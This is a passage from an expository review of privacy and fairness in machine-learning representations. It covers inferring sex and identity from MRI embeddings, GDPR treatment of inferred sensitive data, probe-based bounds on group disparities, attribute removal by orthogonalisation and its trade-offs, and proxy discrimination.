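Medical images carry a similar risk. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (*Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, 2026) used a random forest, a nonlinear classifier, to predict recorded sex from embeddings of brain scans. Balanced accuracy reached 90.9% in a collection of 150 people and 95.5% in one of 69. They also matched embeddings to other scans of the same person, taken weeks or years apart. With the most revealing network, the closest match was the right person more than 90%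 of the time in the larger collection and up to 99% in the smaller one. The set-up favoured the attacker, who had labelled scans from the same collection and always had another scan of the target.

Hiding an attribute in one vector may leave it readable in another. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital notes. For each, they saved the representation at the end of the prompt and the average over the whole prompt. There were five equally large racial groups, so chance accuracy was 20%. A linear probe predicted race from the end-of-prompt vector with 23.0% accuracy after ordinary training and 20.3% after adversarial training. Its accuracy on the average stayed at about 32%, which is still weak evidence about any one patient. Another classifier reached 30% accuracy from the finished summaries alone, so protecting only the vectors would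 achieve little if the summaries were shared. That classifier did equally well on summaries written by people.

### European law on inferred data

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It gives the same protection to data about health, sexual orientation and several other matters, but not to data about sex or age.

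In 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-184/20 that the GDPR's special protection for sensitive data extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian ethics commission that published declarations of interests online. Readers could infer people's sexual orientation from the names of their spouses and partners. By the same reasoning, an embedding that reveals a patient's race could be sensitive data even if no field in the file states it. But the ruling did not concern machine learning, and it leaves open how accurate an inference has to be.

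The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so whether it covers embeddings depends on whether they count as anonymous. In 2014, an advisory body of European data protection authorities named three risks to assess: singling a person out, linking records about the same person, and inferring information about them. Bajar and colleagues report that this body's successor, the European Data Protection Board, kept essentially the same criteria in guidelines issued in 2026. They conclude from their matching and sex-prediction results that replacing scans with embeddings does not by itself make the data anonymous.

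### What a later classifier could exploit

A developer can replace a network's output layer, and the new layer may use information that the old one ignored. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In the mortgage study, slight fine-tuning could make Gemma treat the two groups differently.

For linear classifiers, probe accuracy limits how far apart the decisions for two groups can be. Suppose a new classifier flags 50% of one group and 30% of the other. If we treat each flag as a guess that the person belongs to the first group, the guesses are right for 50% of the first group and 70% of the second, a balanced accuracy of 60%. In general,

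gap in flagging rates = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The new classifier is also a linear probe for group membership, so it can't predict group membership better than the best linear probe does. If the best linear probe, with the best cut-off, has a balanced accuracy of 60%, no linear classifier on the same representations can produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points between the groups. To bound the gap in missed disease, the researcher applies the same reasoning to ill patients only.

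The limit is a worst case. A probe with a balanced accuracy of 92% allows a gap of 84 points, but a classifier trained to detect pneumonia may have a much smaller one. The limit also applies only to the population tested. A probe fitted to limited data may be less accurate than the best possible one, and a nonlinear classifier or a fine-tuned network could produce a larger gap than the limit allows.

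In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) trained new logistic regressions to detect disease from frozen chest X-ray embeddings, then measured how the scores varied with age, sex and race. With embeddings from a Google model, the odds that the classifier assigned to fluid around the lungs were about half as high for Black patients as for White patients of the same age and sex. The odds were about 52% higher for patients who were ten years older. The comparison did not adjust for whether patients had the condition, so these gaps may partly reflect real differences in disease.

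### The case for removing the attribute

Like Kim and colleagues, Weber and colleagues then removed age, sex and race by orthogonalisation, which subtracts the part of each embedding that these attributes predict. With the Google embeddings, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.507 for predicting sex and from 0.871 to 0.509 for identifying Black patients. The average AUROC across 14 diagnostic labels fell only from 0.789 to 0.778, and it rose slightly at a second hospital with another network's embeddings.

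The best argument from supporters of removing an attribute is that removal makes any reliance on it explicit. If age helps with a diagnosis, the developer can add it back as a separate input and see how much weight it gets. Removing attributes from embeddings before release could also stop others from recovering them, although a nonlinear probe might still succeed.

The results on fairness are less convincing. After removal, the scores had no linear relationship with age, sex or race, but computing the subtraction on the test patients themselves guarantees this. The subtraction also requires every new patient's recorded attributes. Two patients with identical embeddings but different recorded races would get different corrected embeddings, so their scores could now depend on the race in their records. Weber and colleagues suggest correcting the classifier's weights instead when these records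 are unavailable.

Decisions can also change a lot while the AUROC stays nearly the same. In the Google embeddings, the AUROC for fluid around the lungs fell only from 0.870 to 0.856, but the share of cases detected fell from 61% to 49%. For an enlarged heart, the share detected fell from 35% to 17%. A new threshold could probably recover much of this loss, but a hospital that kept the old one would miss many more ill patients. Differences in AUROC between patient groups shrank in most cases but did not disappear, while Kim and colleagues found that removing race left the racial gap almost unchanged.

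### When removal creates new bias

Removing an attribute completely can force a model to make different errors in different groups. Suppose 30 of 100 people in group A have a disease, compared with 10 of 100 in group B. If the representations have the same distribution in both groups, any classifier that uses only these representations must flag the same share of each group. If it flags 20 people in each, then at best it misses 10 of the 30 ill people in group A, while in group B it catches all 10 ill people but wrongly flags 10 healthy ones.

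No other flagging rate avoids the problem. If the classifier flags a share r of both groups, its error rate is at least |r − 0.3| in group A and |r − 0.1| in group B, and these add up to at least 0.2, the difference in prevalence. This is the core of Parikh and colleagues' argument against making representations independent of group membership. The argument applies whenever prevalence differs between the groups.

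A weaker requirement is that the representations have the same distribution among ill members of both groups, and the same among healthy members. The classifier then has the same error rates in both groups but can still flag more of group A. However, a flagged person in group A is more likely to be ill than a flagged person in group B. If the classifier detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, 24 of the 31 people flagged in group A are ill (77%), compared with 8 of 17 in group B (47%). If ill patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, matching the distributions may also hide that difference.

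Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of removal on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To widen the difference in prevalence, they deleted half of the positive examples from one group. The table gives averages over three runs. "Error gap" means the difference between groups in true and false positive rates.

| Data | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, attribute removed | Error gap, ordinary training | Error gap, attribute removed | Error gap, removed within each outcome |
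|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch (occupation) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan (credit default) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-ray: fluid in the lungs | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-ray: enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

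Attempts at full removal widened the error gap in four of the seven cases and narrowed it in the other three, including both X-ray tasks. In those three cases, however, the share of positive results that were correct differed more between groups. For fluid in the lungs, this difference doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. The X-ray experiments also didn't remove the attribute completely, since probes could still decode it with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods had removed only some of the information.

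Removal within each outcome did better, and lowered AUROC by at most 0.03, on every dataset except Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 examples. This method also held up better when prevalence changed after training. The ordinary models evidently encoded more group information than they needed, so Parikh and colleagues recommend reducing it to the minimum needed for accurate and fair prediction, rather than to zero.

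This argument depends on the recorded outcomes being correct. If doctors had overlooked disease in one group, equal flagging rates might better match the true rates of disease. Removing the attribute can also do harm when prevalence is equal across groups, if the network uses it to cancel a distortion elsewhere.

### Do internal measures predict biased decisions?

In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared bias inside hundreds of trained models with bias in their decisions and found no correlation that held across settings. Developers who remove attributes to prevent discrimination often assume that a model with less internal bias will make less biased decisions. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) points out that early studies of this question mostly used static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. It describes later results as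 mixed, with weak correlations in some fine-tuned models and stronger ones in some studies of prompting and summarisation.

In 2022, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov used a probe based on description length to measure how easily gender could be extracted from models before and after debiasing. The probe's results tracked the debiasing better than a standard word-association test did, and they revealed cases where the debiasing was superficial. A probe may therefore be a better warning sign of bias than other internal measures, even if it can't predict how much a model's decisions differ by gender.

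Some of the disagreement comes from the measures used. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) notes that earlier studies often used one kind of measure for the model and another for the application, which makes a low correlation hard to interpret. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) reports that an internal measure called BiasLens had a correlation close to 1 with one measure of biased outputs in two Gemma models. Its correlations with other output measures were as low as 0.26. The reported values are consistent with rank correlations over only six items, where even 0.77 would not be statistically significant. The output measure that correlated closely with BiasLens also had a correlation of −0.6 with another output measure, so the choice of output measure could reverse the conclusion.

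*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* tested eight recent language models with Chilean surnames, using prompts instead of probes. When forced to guess, seven of the eight associated elite surnames with high status significantly more than common ones. The largest difference was 62 percentage points, for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But when the models scored otherwise identical applications, the differences for five of them, including Gemini, were statistically equivalent to zero within a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three showed no consistent preference for elite names. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the status association and the effect of surnames on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the association could still be a useful predictor. The near-zero effects in individual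 models are better evidence than this correlation that a strong association need not change decisions.

### Discrimination through correlates

A model's decisions can also disadvantage a group when the model does not use the direction that a probe finds. A lender's model might represent each applicant with three numbers, one each for repayment history, neighbourhood and race. The head gives race a weight of zero but rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods. If 80% of one racial group and 20% of the other live there, the rejection rates differ by 60 percentage points, even between groups with the same repayment history. A probe for race would use the third number, but erasing that number would not change any decisions, and neither would changing only the name on an application.

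Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, breaks this kind of case into several elements: neighbourhood can predict race, the model uses neighbourhood, it does not use race itself, and its decisions are associated with race. The more of these elements are present, and the stronger they are, the more reason there is to call the case proxy discrimination.

They don't settle the matter, though. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant. The variant is more common in some racial groups, so a model that uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia could have all four elements. Yet it would be odd to call this discrimination, because the variant is much more closely connected to the disease than to race.

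To test why the lender's model uses neighbourhood, an auditor could retrain it on data in which neighbourhood no longer predicts race. If the model stopped using neighbourhood, that would suggest it had been useful as a substitute for race. If it continued, neighbourhood might be informative for another reason, such as local unemployment. But there are many ways to break the correlation, and they can give different results. Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination is correct. Almost any useful feature is at least weakly correlated with race, so a ban on every possible proxy would rule out nearly all classification.
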